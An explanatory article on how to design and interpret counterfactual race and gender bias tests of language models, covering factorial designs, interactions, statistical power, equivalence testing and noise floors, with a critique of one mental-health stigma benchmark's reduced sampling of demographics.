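# How many race and gender combinations a bias test of a language model needs

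## How language models are tested for demographic bias

A language model is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Employers, lenders and hospitals can use one to help judge people, and a bias test checks whether those judgements change with a person's race, gender or other characteristics when they should not. The tester writes a vignette, which is a short description of a fictitious person followed by questions, and records the model's answers. The tester then changes only the person's race or gender, asks again and compares the answers. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because the second version represents how the same person would have fared with a different race or gender, which nobody can observe for a real applicant or patient.

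In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave medical cases to 17 models. One case describes three hours of sudden pain in the left flank, vomiting and blood in the urine. The model answers as an emergency physician, rating the pain from 0 to 10 and choosing a class of painkiller, from none up to a strong opioid. The patient is "a 38-year-old Black woman" in one version, a White man of the same age in another, and so on for all eight combinations of four races and two sexes. Young and Matthews then compared the answers for each of the other seven patients with those for the White man, case by case.

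A single changed answer is weak evidence of bias, since most models choose their words partly at random. When Young and Matthews gave Ministral 3, a small model from the company Mistral AI, the identical prompt twice, its decision on strong opioids differed in 17% of the pairs. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, it differed in 19%. The 17% is the noise floor, the rate at which outputs change when nothing relevant in the prompt has changed. To show bias, a tester has to find a difference that random variation alone would not produce, which usually means asking each question several times.

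The method is much older than language models. British sociologists began using it in the 1960s with matched pairs of actors who applied for jobs and housing, and from 1969 with written applications, as Riach and Rich recount in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002). In the first written test, by Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, applicants with names like John Robinson were twice as likely to get an interview as applicants with Indian names, according to Riach and Rich's encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*. In the best-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random to 4,870 résumés and sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. The employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names.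 Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. These researchers could not send one employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer would have noticed. A tester can give a language model identical text under different names by starting a new conversation for each request.

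### Attributes, combinations and effects that add

An attribute is a characteristic of the described person that the tester varies, such as race, and its levels are the values it can take, such as "Hispanic". A combination is one level of each attribute, for instance a Hispanic woman with a college education. A full crossing (statisticians say "full factorial design") tests every combination, while a reduced design tests only some of them.

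A bias test can signal a person's race or gender with an explicit label ("Black woman") or a less direct cue, such as a name or pronoun. Names are closer to what a model would process in a real file, but they can signal more than race. Riach and Rich object that distinctively Black names in the United States are associated with a lower social background, so an employer may be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan had already examined this by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Researchers can also ask a language model directly which race and gender it infers. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this with real job applications after changing the names and pronouns. In most cases, the models' answers matched the intended race and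 gender more than 90% of the time.

Suppose now that a model screens loan applications from four groups of people who are alike in everything but race and gender, and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 65% |
| Black | 60% | 55% |

The rate is 5 points lower for women than for men, among both White applicants (70 to 65) and Black applicants (60 to 55). It is 10 points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, among both men and women. A main effect is the change in the output when one attribute changes, averaged over the levels of the others, so the main effect of gender is 5 points and the main effect of race is 10. Because the effects add, someone who had tested only White men, White women and Black men could calculate the rate for Black women: 70 − 5 − 10 = 55.

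Change one cell, so that the model approves only 45% of Black women:

| | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Black | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The sum still predicts 55% for Black women, which is off by 10 points. This error is the interaction, the part of a combination's result that adding the separate effects of its attributes does not predict. It also equals the difference between the two gender gaps (15 − 5 = 10), and the race gap among women minus the race gap among men (20 − 10 = 10). Textbooks and software sometimes report the interaction as 5, by averaging over two differences, or as 2.5, by spreading the discrepancy over all four cells. Readers therefore need to know which convention a study uses.

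The main effects have also changed. The main effect of gender is now 10 points, the average of 5 and 15, which is not the actual gap for either White or Black applicants. If the two gaps pointed in opposite directions, the average could be zero. A main effect is a good summary when the effects of race and gender add, but when they don't, it may not describe any actual group.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's data contain a real table of this shape, with résumé quality in place of gender. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names. If the effects of name and résumé quality had simply added, the last figure would have been 8.48%, so the interaction is 1.78 points. This result is often quoted, but it is less certain than the overall racial gap. With about 1,200 résumés in each cell, and treating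 callbacks as independent, the standard error of the interaction (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly 1.6 points, so chance alone could easily have produced an interaction this large.

### How the count grows

The number of combinations is the product of the number of levels in each attribute. Three races, two genders and three education levels make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and adding three age bands would make 54. A modest study might test each combination on 10 cases, with 5 questions per case, 4 models, 2 prompt wordings and 5 repeated runs. This requires 2,000 model calls for one combination and 36,000 for all 18.

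Published tests are often larger. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, crossed nine ages, three genders and five races to make 135 combinations. They applied these to 70 decisions, such as granting a loan or a visa, which gave 9,450 prompts before any rewording. They avoided repeated runs by reading the probability that the model gave to the word "yes", whereas most testers see only the answer. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, or 6,408 applications per model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used only four combinations of race and gender but 24,024 sets of candidate profiles. Each model in the gender comparison therefore judged 96,096 profiles, and thirteen models gave about 1.25 million answers in total.

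Bias tests cost very little when they use short answers from small models. Young and Matthews collected 3,120 answers from each of twelve paid model configurations for $14.68, about a twenty-fifth of a cent per answer. At that price, the 36,000 calls of the full crossing above would cost about $14, and testing only one combination would save about $13. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, a scale that is hard to imagine with human recruiters.

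Many models can reason, writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes a test more expensive because the provider charges for every word. Young and Matthews paid $0.50 to test GLM-4.6 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the model produced about 22 times as much text and cost $6.81 for the same questions. At that rate, the 36,000 calls would cost about $79. That is still not a large research budget, but leading models cost more than the mostly small ones in this panel, and long inputs such as Gaebler and colleagues' interview transcripts also raise the cost.

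Time limits the size of a test when a laboratory runs the model on its own machines. Young and Matthews found long reasoning too slow on their local hardware, so they cut those runs from 56 cases to six but kept all eight combinations of race and gender. A tester can therefore cut cases instead of combinations, but with only six cases, no difference could have passed their statistical test once they corrected for making seven comparisons.

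Scoring is usually the most laborious part of a bias test. A program can count yes and no answers or average pain ratings with almost no effort, but a person or another model has to read free-text answers. If a clinician needs two minutes per answer, 36,000 answers take 1,200 hours and 2,000 take about 67. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) had two clinical experts rate 100 passages of model reasoning, then used another language model to judge the full set. They describe even the model judge as "costly to run at scale". Young and Matthews asked for a one-sentence reason with every answer and stored the reasons, but did not analyse them.

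Other costs barely depend on the number of combinations. Writing good cases takes expert time, but the tester pays for it only once, and a case with blanks for race, gender and education can produce 18 versions as easily as two. The financial argument for a reduced design is therefore strong when people or expensive models score open text, but rather weak when the answers are single words or numbers.

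### Two reasons to vary demographics

Researchers vary the described person for two different purposes, and how much a reduced design loses depends on which one they have.

In a study of demographic bias, the target quantity (the number the study sets out to estimate) is a gap between groups. Gao and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether a model calls back White applicants more often than Black ones, and men more often than women. Tamkin and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues, and Young and Matthews also set out to measure gaps.

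Other studies measure something other than demographic bias and vary demographics only so that the result does not rest on one kind of person. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, measured how much stigma models show toward people with conditions such as depression and schizophrenia, for example by asking whether the model would be willing to have the person live next door. They varied gender, race and education because results from vignettes about White men alone might not have held for anyone else. Sankar and colleagues reused the vignettes for the same purpose, but drew one of the six demographic combinations at random instead of using them all. Both studies mainly measure a level of stigma, averaged over the people described.

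The loan table with the altered cell shows how much the two purposes differ. Suppose a tester leaves out Black women. If the tester wants the average approval rate over the four combinations, the remaining three give 65% instead of the true 60%, an error that may be tolerable. If the tester wants the gender gap among Black applicants, which is 15 points, the remaining data give no estimate of it. The only gender gap left in the data is the 5 points among White applicants, and using that for everyone means assuming that the effects of race and gender add.

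Even the average approval rate depends on how much weight each combination gets. The 60% figure weights the four combinations equally. If 40% of the real applicants were White men, 40% White women, 10% Black men and 10% Black women, the approval rate would be 64.5%. A study of the second kind can estimate either figure, but it has to choose one, because a random draw that gives every combination the same chance estimates the 60%.

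## A mental health benchmark that tests one of six combinations

The vignettes that Sankar and colleagues gave to language models come from the General Social Survey, whose interviewers used them with representative samples of American adults in 1996, 2006 and 2018. Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021) analysed these three rounds, which make up the US National Stigma Studies, in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*. Each respondent heard one vignette about someone who showed signs of schizophrenia, major depression or alcohol dependence, or, as a control, someone who had only ordinary daily troubles. The vignette described behaviour without naming a diagnosis. The interviewer then asked questions such as whether the respondent would be willing to work closely with the person or have them marry into the family, and how likely the person was to be violent.

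The survey randomly varied the person's sex, race (African American, Hispanic or White) and education (eighth grade, high school or college). This makes 18 combinations, or 72 versions across the four conditions. The 2018 round had 1,171 respondents, so an average of about 16 people heard each version.

Moore and colleagues, in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested five language models on a full crossing of the same vignettes. Each model answered 14 questions about each of the 72 versions, for a total of 1,008 prompts. (The list in their appendix has only 13 questions.) A vignette might open with "Maria is a Hispanic woman who has completed college", so the main cue for race and gender is an explicit label. They ran the models at temperature zero, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, and collected one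 answer per prompt.

Sankar and colleagues, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, doubled the number of conditions to eight by adding borderline personality disorder, eating disorders, bipolar disorder and psychosis. Testing each condition with every combination of race, gender and education level would have needed 18 × 8 = 144 vignettes. They instead drew one of the six combinations of race and gender at random for each pairing of condition and education level, using the seed 42.

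| | Moore and colleagues | Sankar and colleagues | Eight conditions, full crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Education levels | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race and gender combinations for each condition and education level | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Vignettes | 72 | 24 | 144 |
| Prompts per model (14 questions each) | 1,008 | 336 | 2,016 |

Testing one combination instead of six avoids more work than the table shows, because the 336 prompts are for one model and one way of prompting. Sankar and colleagues tested eight models and asked for written reasoning under two sets of instructions. Testing all six combinations would have added 26,880 responses for the model that judged the reasoning to evaluate.

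The household survey also assigned race and gender at random, but it made a new draw for every respondent, or nearly 300 draws per condition in 2018. Sankar and colleagues made three per condition. Three draws cannot cover six combinations, and a condition can end up with no women or no Hispanic people.

### The evidence that race and gender make no difference

Sankar and colleagues justify sampling by writing that previous work and their own findings "show that race and gender do not affect the results"; they do not give cost as their reason. For the previous work, they cite Pescosolido and colleagues and Moore and colleagues.

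Pescosolido and colleagues compared demographic groups of survey respondents, such as men with women and White with non-White respondents, on their willingness to associate with someone who has depression. Most of the differences were small or uncertain, but in 2018 an estimated 27% of non-White respondents and 12% of White respondents did not want the person as a neighbour, and 20% of men and 10% of women did not want to spend an evening with them. These comparisons don't bear on the reduced design, because they show how rejection varies with the demographics of the respondent, not of the person with depression.

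The analysis uses the race, sex and education of the person in the vignette only as control variables, so the regressions hold them constant while comparing years or groups of respondents. The regressions also estimate an effect for each control variable, but the article does not report those estimates.

Pescosolido and colleagues also found that the trends over time looked much the same with and without adjustment for demographic characteristics, and they took this as a sign that such characteristics explain little of the stigma. The same reasoning doesn't work for the characteristics of the person in the vignette, because the designers assigned them at random. Suppose that respondents in 1996 rejected 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the vignettes, and that respondents in 2018 rejected 50% and 30%. About half the vignettes in each year describe men, so the overall rate falls from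 50% to 40%. If an analyst adjusts for sex by comparing men with men and women with women, the fall is still 10 points, even though the described person's sex makes a difference of 20 points in each year.

Other psychological research gives some reason to expect that gender matters. Psychologists have reported that the stigma of mental illness differs between men and women: people associate mental illness more with women, while men are less likely to seek help, and stigma is a leading barrier. A language model that has learned these associations might treat a depressed man differently from a depressed woman but show no such difference for schizophrenia. An average over all conditions could hide most of this interaction between gender and condition.

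Even a convincing null result in people might not hold for language models. When Moore and colleagues compared the two on these vignettes, the 2018 respondents showed about as much stigma toward the person with daily troubles as toward the others, while the models showed none toward that person.

Moore and colleagues' own study is the more relevant citation because they tested models and had all 18 combinations. But the statistical tests in their April 2025 preprint compare conditions with each other and models with each other. The results section does not compare results by the described person's race or gender, and their summary page also breaks the results down only by condition and model. The published conference version or its accompanying code and data may include a demographic comparison, but Sankar and colleagues do not cite a particular table or figure.

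For a few questions, the published results rule out an effect of race or gender, because every person described got the same answer. All five models always answered that they would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, and none gave stigmatizing answers about the person with daily troubles. This is fairly weak evidence that race and gender have no effect in general, because a model that rejects everyone on one question may still treat people differently on a question where it rejects half of them.

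The averages don't show which people a model stigmatizes. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers about alcohol dependence 43% of the time, a figure that combines several questions and 18 described people. If a model rejects nine of the 18 on a single question, the rate is 50% whether the nine are all the men or a mixture of men and women of all three races. Moore and colleagues tested every combination of race and gender, so their data can distinguish these cases, but only if someone splits the answers by gender.

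The remaining analysis is Sankar and colleagues' own. In their appendix, they report that race and gender "do not significantly affect model responses" in "preliminary analyses". They give no numbers and don't say which models they tested, how many prompts they used, how large the differences were, or whether "responses" means the chosen answers or the reasoning. The word "significantly" also makes this claim more cautious than the one in the main text, since a test on too little data can easily miss a real effect.

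The researchers may have run more than the final 24 vignettes at some point. The final design has three vignettes about schizophrenia, one for each education level, but the example passages in the appendix are about four people with schizophrenia: Juan, Maria, John and Mary. Some of these passages may come from an earlier, larger run, which could also be the source of the preliminary analysis. This is a guess, and even if it is right, we still don't know what the analysis found.

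They report that the level of education, like race and gender, "did not affect the outcomes", yet they kept all three levels to preserve the diversity of the sample. By the reasoning they applied to race and gender, they could have sampled education too. In the reduced set, the eighth-grade and college versions of a condition usually differ in race or gender as well as in schooling, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of education.

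### Multiple-choice answers and written reasoning

The earlier studies scored multiple-choice answers. Even if race and gender had no effect on those answers, they might affect the main measure in Sankar and colleagues, which is stigma in the text that a model writes before and alongside its answer. Sankar and colleagues told each model to think step by step in a scratchpad and then give a short rationale. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, searched this text for stigmatizing passages and rated each from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). A response counts as stigmatizing if it has at least one passage rated 2 or higher.

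Multiple-choice scoring discards a lot of information. The willingness questions have four grades, from "definitely unwilling" to "definitely willing", but both the survey analysis and Sankar and colleagues reduce them to two. If a model were definitely willing to befriend Mary and only probably willing to befriend Juan, both answers would get the same score. The model's reasoning might reveal the difference, for instance in a remark about Juan with no equivalent for Mary. Pescosolido and colleagues counted "do not know" as unwilling, while Sankar and colleagues count it as non-stigmatizing.

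In Sankar and colleagues' tests, telling models to act as expert therapists typically made their multiple-choice answers less stigmatizing but tended to make their reasoning more so. The more capable Claude models gave better answers without a matching improvement in their reasoning. Changing the race of the person in the vignette could likewise affect answers and reasoning differently.

In the earlier multiple-choice test, models gave no stigmatizing answers about the person with daily troubles, so the test could not detect an effect of race or gender. Sankar and colleagues gave each model 42 prompts about daily troubles (three vignettes with 14 questions each). The judge attached 18 stigma tags to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and between 40 and 58 to that of each of the other models in their main comparison. Most of these tags mark passages that treat ordinary worries as symptoms of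 illness. With this many tags, the count could vary with the described person's race or gender.

One tagged passage responds to a vignette about John, an African American man with daily troubles who has completed eighth grade. The model was asked whether it would be willing to have him marry into the family and chose "probably willing", which counts as non-stigmatizing. But its reasoning included the sentence "John's emotional struggles and educational background are noted". The annotators rated this 3.5 for severity and categorized it as reasoning that attributes stigma to the person's demographics instead of the condition. They add that mentioning his schooling is especially problematic because John is African American, "potentially compounding stigma with race and class factors".

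The obvious way to check whether John's race mattered is to ask the same question about a White man with daily troubles and an eighth-grade education. A full crossing includes that man, along with a Hispanic man and three women with the same schooling. The reduced design includes only one person for each condition and education level, so it has no one to compare with John. The model did not mention race and may well have written the same sentence about a White John. The passage is therefore poor evidence of racial bias, but it does show that a demographic detail can enter the reasoning while the answer remains acceptable.

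Sankar and colleagues report that models referred to education in their reasoning, often in a stigmatizing way, even though the level of education did not affect the outcomes. The same could be true of race and gender, in which case a test based only on the chosen answers would show no effect.

### What the smaller test can still measure

Sankar and colleagues have a good defence because they set out to measure stigma toward mental health conditions, not racial bias. Their main finding is that models' reasoning contains more stigma than their answers, and the random draw does little harm to it. Sankar and colleagues scored answers and reasoning for the same 24 described people, so the mix of races and genders is the same for both. A different draw might have made the gap somewhat larger or smaller, but it wouldn't change the gap for these 24 people. The cutoff for counting a passage as stigmatizing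 is probably a bigger concern. When they counted only passages rated 3 or higher, the gap persisted for most models but largely disappeared for the Llama models.

Comparisons between models are protected in the same way because every model read about the same people, but comparisons between conditions are not, because each condition has its own three people. Suppose a model's reasoning is stigmatizing 12 percentage points more often for men than for women in every condition. A condition with two men and one woman will then score 4 points higher than a condition with one man and two women, although the model treats the two conditions identically. If one condition had three men and the other had three women, the false difference would be 12 points.

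Sankar and colleagues found that the models largely agreed on the ranking of conditions. Eating disorders, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia received the most stigma tags, and psychosis and borderline personality disorder the fewest. They suggest that this agreement may reflect biases in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the agreement doesn't rule out an effect of which people were drawn. If gender affects the output of several models in the same way, and all of them are given the same three people, they will produce similar rankings that are partly due to those people.

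The draw of race and gender is less likely to explain the differences in the kind of stigma. Assumptions of danger appear mostly in the passages about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, as public stereotypes would lead one to expect, while the passages about eating disorders and bipolar disorder mostly treat the person's behaviour as a symptom. Three draws per condition seem unlikely to produce that whole pattern.

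The reduced design also left enough prompts for more conditions. Fully crossing one condition takes 18 × 14 = 252 prompts, so the 336 prompts that covered eight conditions would have been enough for only one such crossing. For researchers who want to collect many kinds of stigmatizing reasoning, eight conditions with three people each are probably more useful than one condition with 18. Drawing the people at random was also better than making them all White men, which would have taken the same number of prompts.

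This defence does not depend on the claim that race and gender have no effect. Sankar and colleagues could have written that they average over race and gender and do not estimate the effect of either, and their main result would have been just as strong. The claim matters more to people who reuse the benchmark. They might assume the 24 vignettes have already been checked for racial bias, or try to use them for such a check, but no two vignettes describe people who differ only in race or gender.

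## What a finding of no effect establishes

When Sankar and colleagues write that race and gender "do not significantly affect model responses", they could be describing any of four situations:

- They found no statistically significant difference, perhaps because they had too little data.
- They had enough data to show that the average difference is smaller than a stated margin.
- The average difference is near zero because the model treats men better in some cases and women better in others.
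- The model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt, so no difference could appear.

Someone who wants to leave race and gender combinations out of a test needs to know which of these is true.

### How small an effect a test can detect

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In a large sample, this requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap between men and women is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of studies will miss it because random error pushes their estimates below the threshold. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, called 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable effect is therefore about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

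Suppose a model answers yes about half the time, and a tester collects n independent answers about each gender. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.5/n), which gives these figures:

| Independent answers per gender | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23.6 points | 66 points |
| 216 | 4.8 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 3.2 points | 9 points |

A full crossing of 18 people gives nine answers per gender for one question about one condition. If a model rejects seven of the nine men and two of the nine women, the rejection rates differ by 56 percentage points. But Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.057, so a researcher could truthfully report no significant effect of gender.

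Combining answers across questions and conditions lets a test detect smaller gaps. Moore and colleagues' 72 vignettes describe 36 men and 36 women. Six questions per vignette would give 216 answers per gender, and their full set of 14 gives 504. But halving the detectable gap takes four times as many answers. To detect the 5-point gender gap in the loan example, a tester would need nearly 1,600 independent answers per gender.

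### Why more answers can add little information

Answers about the same vignette usually aren't independent. If a vignette makes someone sound very ill, a model may reject that person on most of the 14 questions, so the answers partly repeat each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per vignette and r is the correlation between them. With 14 answers per vignette and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 4.9, so the 504 answers per gender would carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. The smallest detectable gap would be about 20 points instead of 9.

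Repeating a prompt has the same limitation. Ten thousand answers about one man and one woman would show precisely how a model treats those two vignettes, but little about how it treats others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that researchers who treat repeated answers as coming from different people get confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) that are too narrow. The error can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that, on two popular benchmarks, standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

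Testers can reduce the problem by comparing a man and a woman in the same case, which removes the effect of whatever the two versions share. The number of cases still matters, because the gender gap may differ from case to case. In the first part of their pain audit, Young and Matthews had 30 or 60 pairs of answers for each comparison but only six cases. When they treated every pair as independent, the smallest difference they could detect in strong-opioid recommendations was between 4 and 14 points, depending on the model and the type of cue. Some confidence intervals extended to 20 points or more when they treated the case as the unit of analysis.

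When a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is roughly what Moore and colleagues aimed for by setting the temperature to zero, the sampling error comes from the choice of vignettes. If such a model rejects seven of nine men and two of nine women, the gap on those 18 vignettes is 56 points, whatever a significance test shows, but other vignettes might give a different gap. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and the standard error estimates how much the result would typically vary between draws. This is an idealization, because researchers seldom draw vignettes at random. But they usually want to know whether a gap would persist with other symptoms or wordings, and 18 vignettes provide little evidence about that.

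### Showing that an effect is small

To show that an effect is small, researchers use an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups are alike. It has four steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, such as 5 points in either direction.
2. Estimate the gap and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in favour of men, and separately whether they rule out one of 5 points or more in favour of women, each at the 5% level.
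4. If the data rule out both, conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 points.

A shortcut gives the same result: check whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, lies entirely within the margin. (It is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.) With a margin of 5 points, a study could end in any of these ways:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
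|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 4.7 to 11.3 | Yes | No |

A researcher who looked only at significance would report "no effect" for both studies with an estimated gap of 1 point, although the less precise study is compatible with a gap of 7 points. The 3-point gap is real but small. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports similar results. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10.

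Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Even if the true gap is zero, a tester needs about 1,700 independent answers per gender to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points, and about 430 to show that it is under 10. With nine answers per gender, a test in which the model rejected men and women equally often still could not rule out a gap of up to about 39 points.

The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which depends on the use. For a lender with 100,000 female applicants, a 2-point gap in approval rates means 2,000 loans. Another approach is to start from a previously reported effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set their margins at the disparities found by an earlier study of charitable aid, including 0.067 positions when a model ranks candidates. They could rule out a ranking penalty of that size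 in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage, where their estimates were less precise.

Researchers sometimes compute the margin afterwards, by finding the smallest one that their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that this bounds the effect but doesn't demonstrate equivalence. A bound of 30 points can be reported honestly, but it hardly supports a claim that gender doesn't matter.

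### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Young and Matthews reported equivalence tests, smallest detectable effects and noise floors together, so their audit shows how much a careful null result can establish. They began with four small models and six cases of their own, then extended the audit to 17 models. They ran some models at several reasoning settings or numerical precisions, for a total of 24 configurations. Seventeen of these configurations also answered 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and another used names to suggest them.

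Across the audit they made 1,386 comparisons with the White man. Before any correction, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On its own, this is only a failure to find a difference. The equivalence tests on the 50 clinician-written cases are more informative:

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be within the margin |
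|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 1 point | 238 of 238 |
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
| High dose recommended | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

They chose the 1-point margin because it is half the change in pain that clinicians consider important, and they acknowledge that it is generous for a comparison between groups. The generous margin makes little difference here, since nearly every comparison also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

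The margin matters much more for opioids. In a study of emergency patients that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A result within a 10-point margin rules out that 11-point gap, but not one of 8 points. With a 5-point margin, about half of the comparisons of high-dose recommendations are inconclusive. The six-case results are even weaker. Young and Matthews describe the opioid findings as no detected difference, not as proof that none exists.

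They did find six significant differences when they corrected only for the seven comparisons within each test. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for the White man. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points, which is again statistically significant but well within the margin. They had not registered the analysis in advance, so these results are exploratory.

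### Averages and answers that hide an effect

An equivalence test on an average can miss large effects that point in opposite directions. If a model approves women 15 percentage points more often than men in half of the cases and 15 points less often in the other half, the average gap is zero. More data from the same mix of cases only makes the estimate more precise, so the model will eventually pass an equivalence test at any margin.

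To find such effects, a tester has to run both versions of each case many times and check whether the gap varies between cases by more than chance would produce. Detecting this interaction between gender and case usually takes more data than detecting an average gap. Young and Matthews' equivalence results concern averages over cases, so they don't rule out opposite effects in, say, migraine and back pain.

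A test can also fail to find an effect because the answers barely vary. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their ratings for a given case were the same regardless of the patient's race or sex. This doesn't show how the models would rate pain without a number to copy. The researchers removed the number from the main study, but one small model, Llama 3.2, still gave each of the six cases a fixed rating.

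Rates near 0% or 100% cause a similar problem. On the clinician-written cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other patient's rate could be more than 5 points higher. The same limit applies to the models in Moore and colleagues' study that always rejected the person with alcohol dependence as a family member.

Models may also give equal answers because of the test's format. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four candidates, with ties allowed. The applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, and the models tied the candidates every time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking estimates on candidates with different qualifications instead.

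Temperature zero can hide an effect in the same way, because the model always gives its most probable answer. If the probability of "yes" is 70% for men and 55% for women, the answer is "yes" for both and the 15-point difference disappears. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the answer is "yes" for men and "no" for women, and a 4-point difference looks like a 100-point one.

### Why a high noise floor cuts both ways

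Many bias tests report how often a model's answers change with the person's race or gender. That figure means little without the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated. If a model answers "yes" to a prompt 90% of the time, two runs of that prompt will give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If it answers "yes" 50% of the time, two runs will give different answers half the time.

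Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor by running 16 medical vignettes up to ten times on each of six models. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of paired decisions disagreed, depending on the model. For their main model, the rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care but 17.9% for decisions about whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. A tester therefore can't assume that a floor measured on one model or question applies to another.

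For a yes-or-no answer, the expected disagreement rate between two demographic groups is the average of their noise floors plus the square of the difference in their probabilities of a "yes". Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time for men and 60% for women. The noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the square of 0.1 adds 1 point. The expected disagreement rate is therefore 50%, only 1 point above the noise, although the bias is 10 points.

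In the pain audit, Ministral 3's opioid decisions differed only 1.7 percentage points more often between patients than between runs of the same prompt, and chance could easily explain that excess. But if the excess is real, the formula implies that changing the patient typically shifts the probability of a strong opioid by about 13 percentage points within a case, since 0.13 squared is about 0.017. The disagreement rate therefore cannot distinguish a model with no bias from one with sizeable biases that vary by case.

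The signed gap is the better measure of an average bias in one direction. In the example above, it is the full 10 points. Random disagreement cancels out of the signed gap as the tester adds independent cases, so a tester can still detect bias in a noisy model but needs more data to do it.

### Comparing demographic changes with paraphrases

Repeating a prompt measures only one kind of noise. Small changes in wording unrelated to race or gender may also change a model's answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered about the same amount of text, changed 14.1%, and the difference was not significant. For a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and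 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

They then repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only five of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did, and all five concerned colourful language, not gender. Some of the earlier findings may therefore have reflected ordinary sensitivity to wording. However, paraphrases can slightly change the meaning, which would raise the baseline and make real demographic effects harder to find.

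Names can add noise of this kind too. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of the other seven groups slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews had used two White male names, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. The other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have mistaken a quirk of that name for an effect of race and sex.

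A test can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a patient could manage at home. Swapping the patient's gender changed the two models' answers by almost the same amount. The change was statistically significant for the larger model but not for the smaller one, whose answers varied more than twice as much when the prompt stayed the same.

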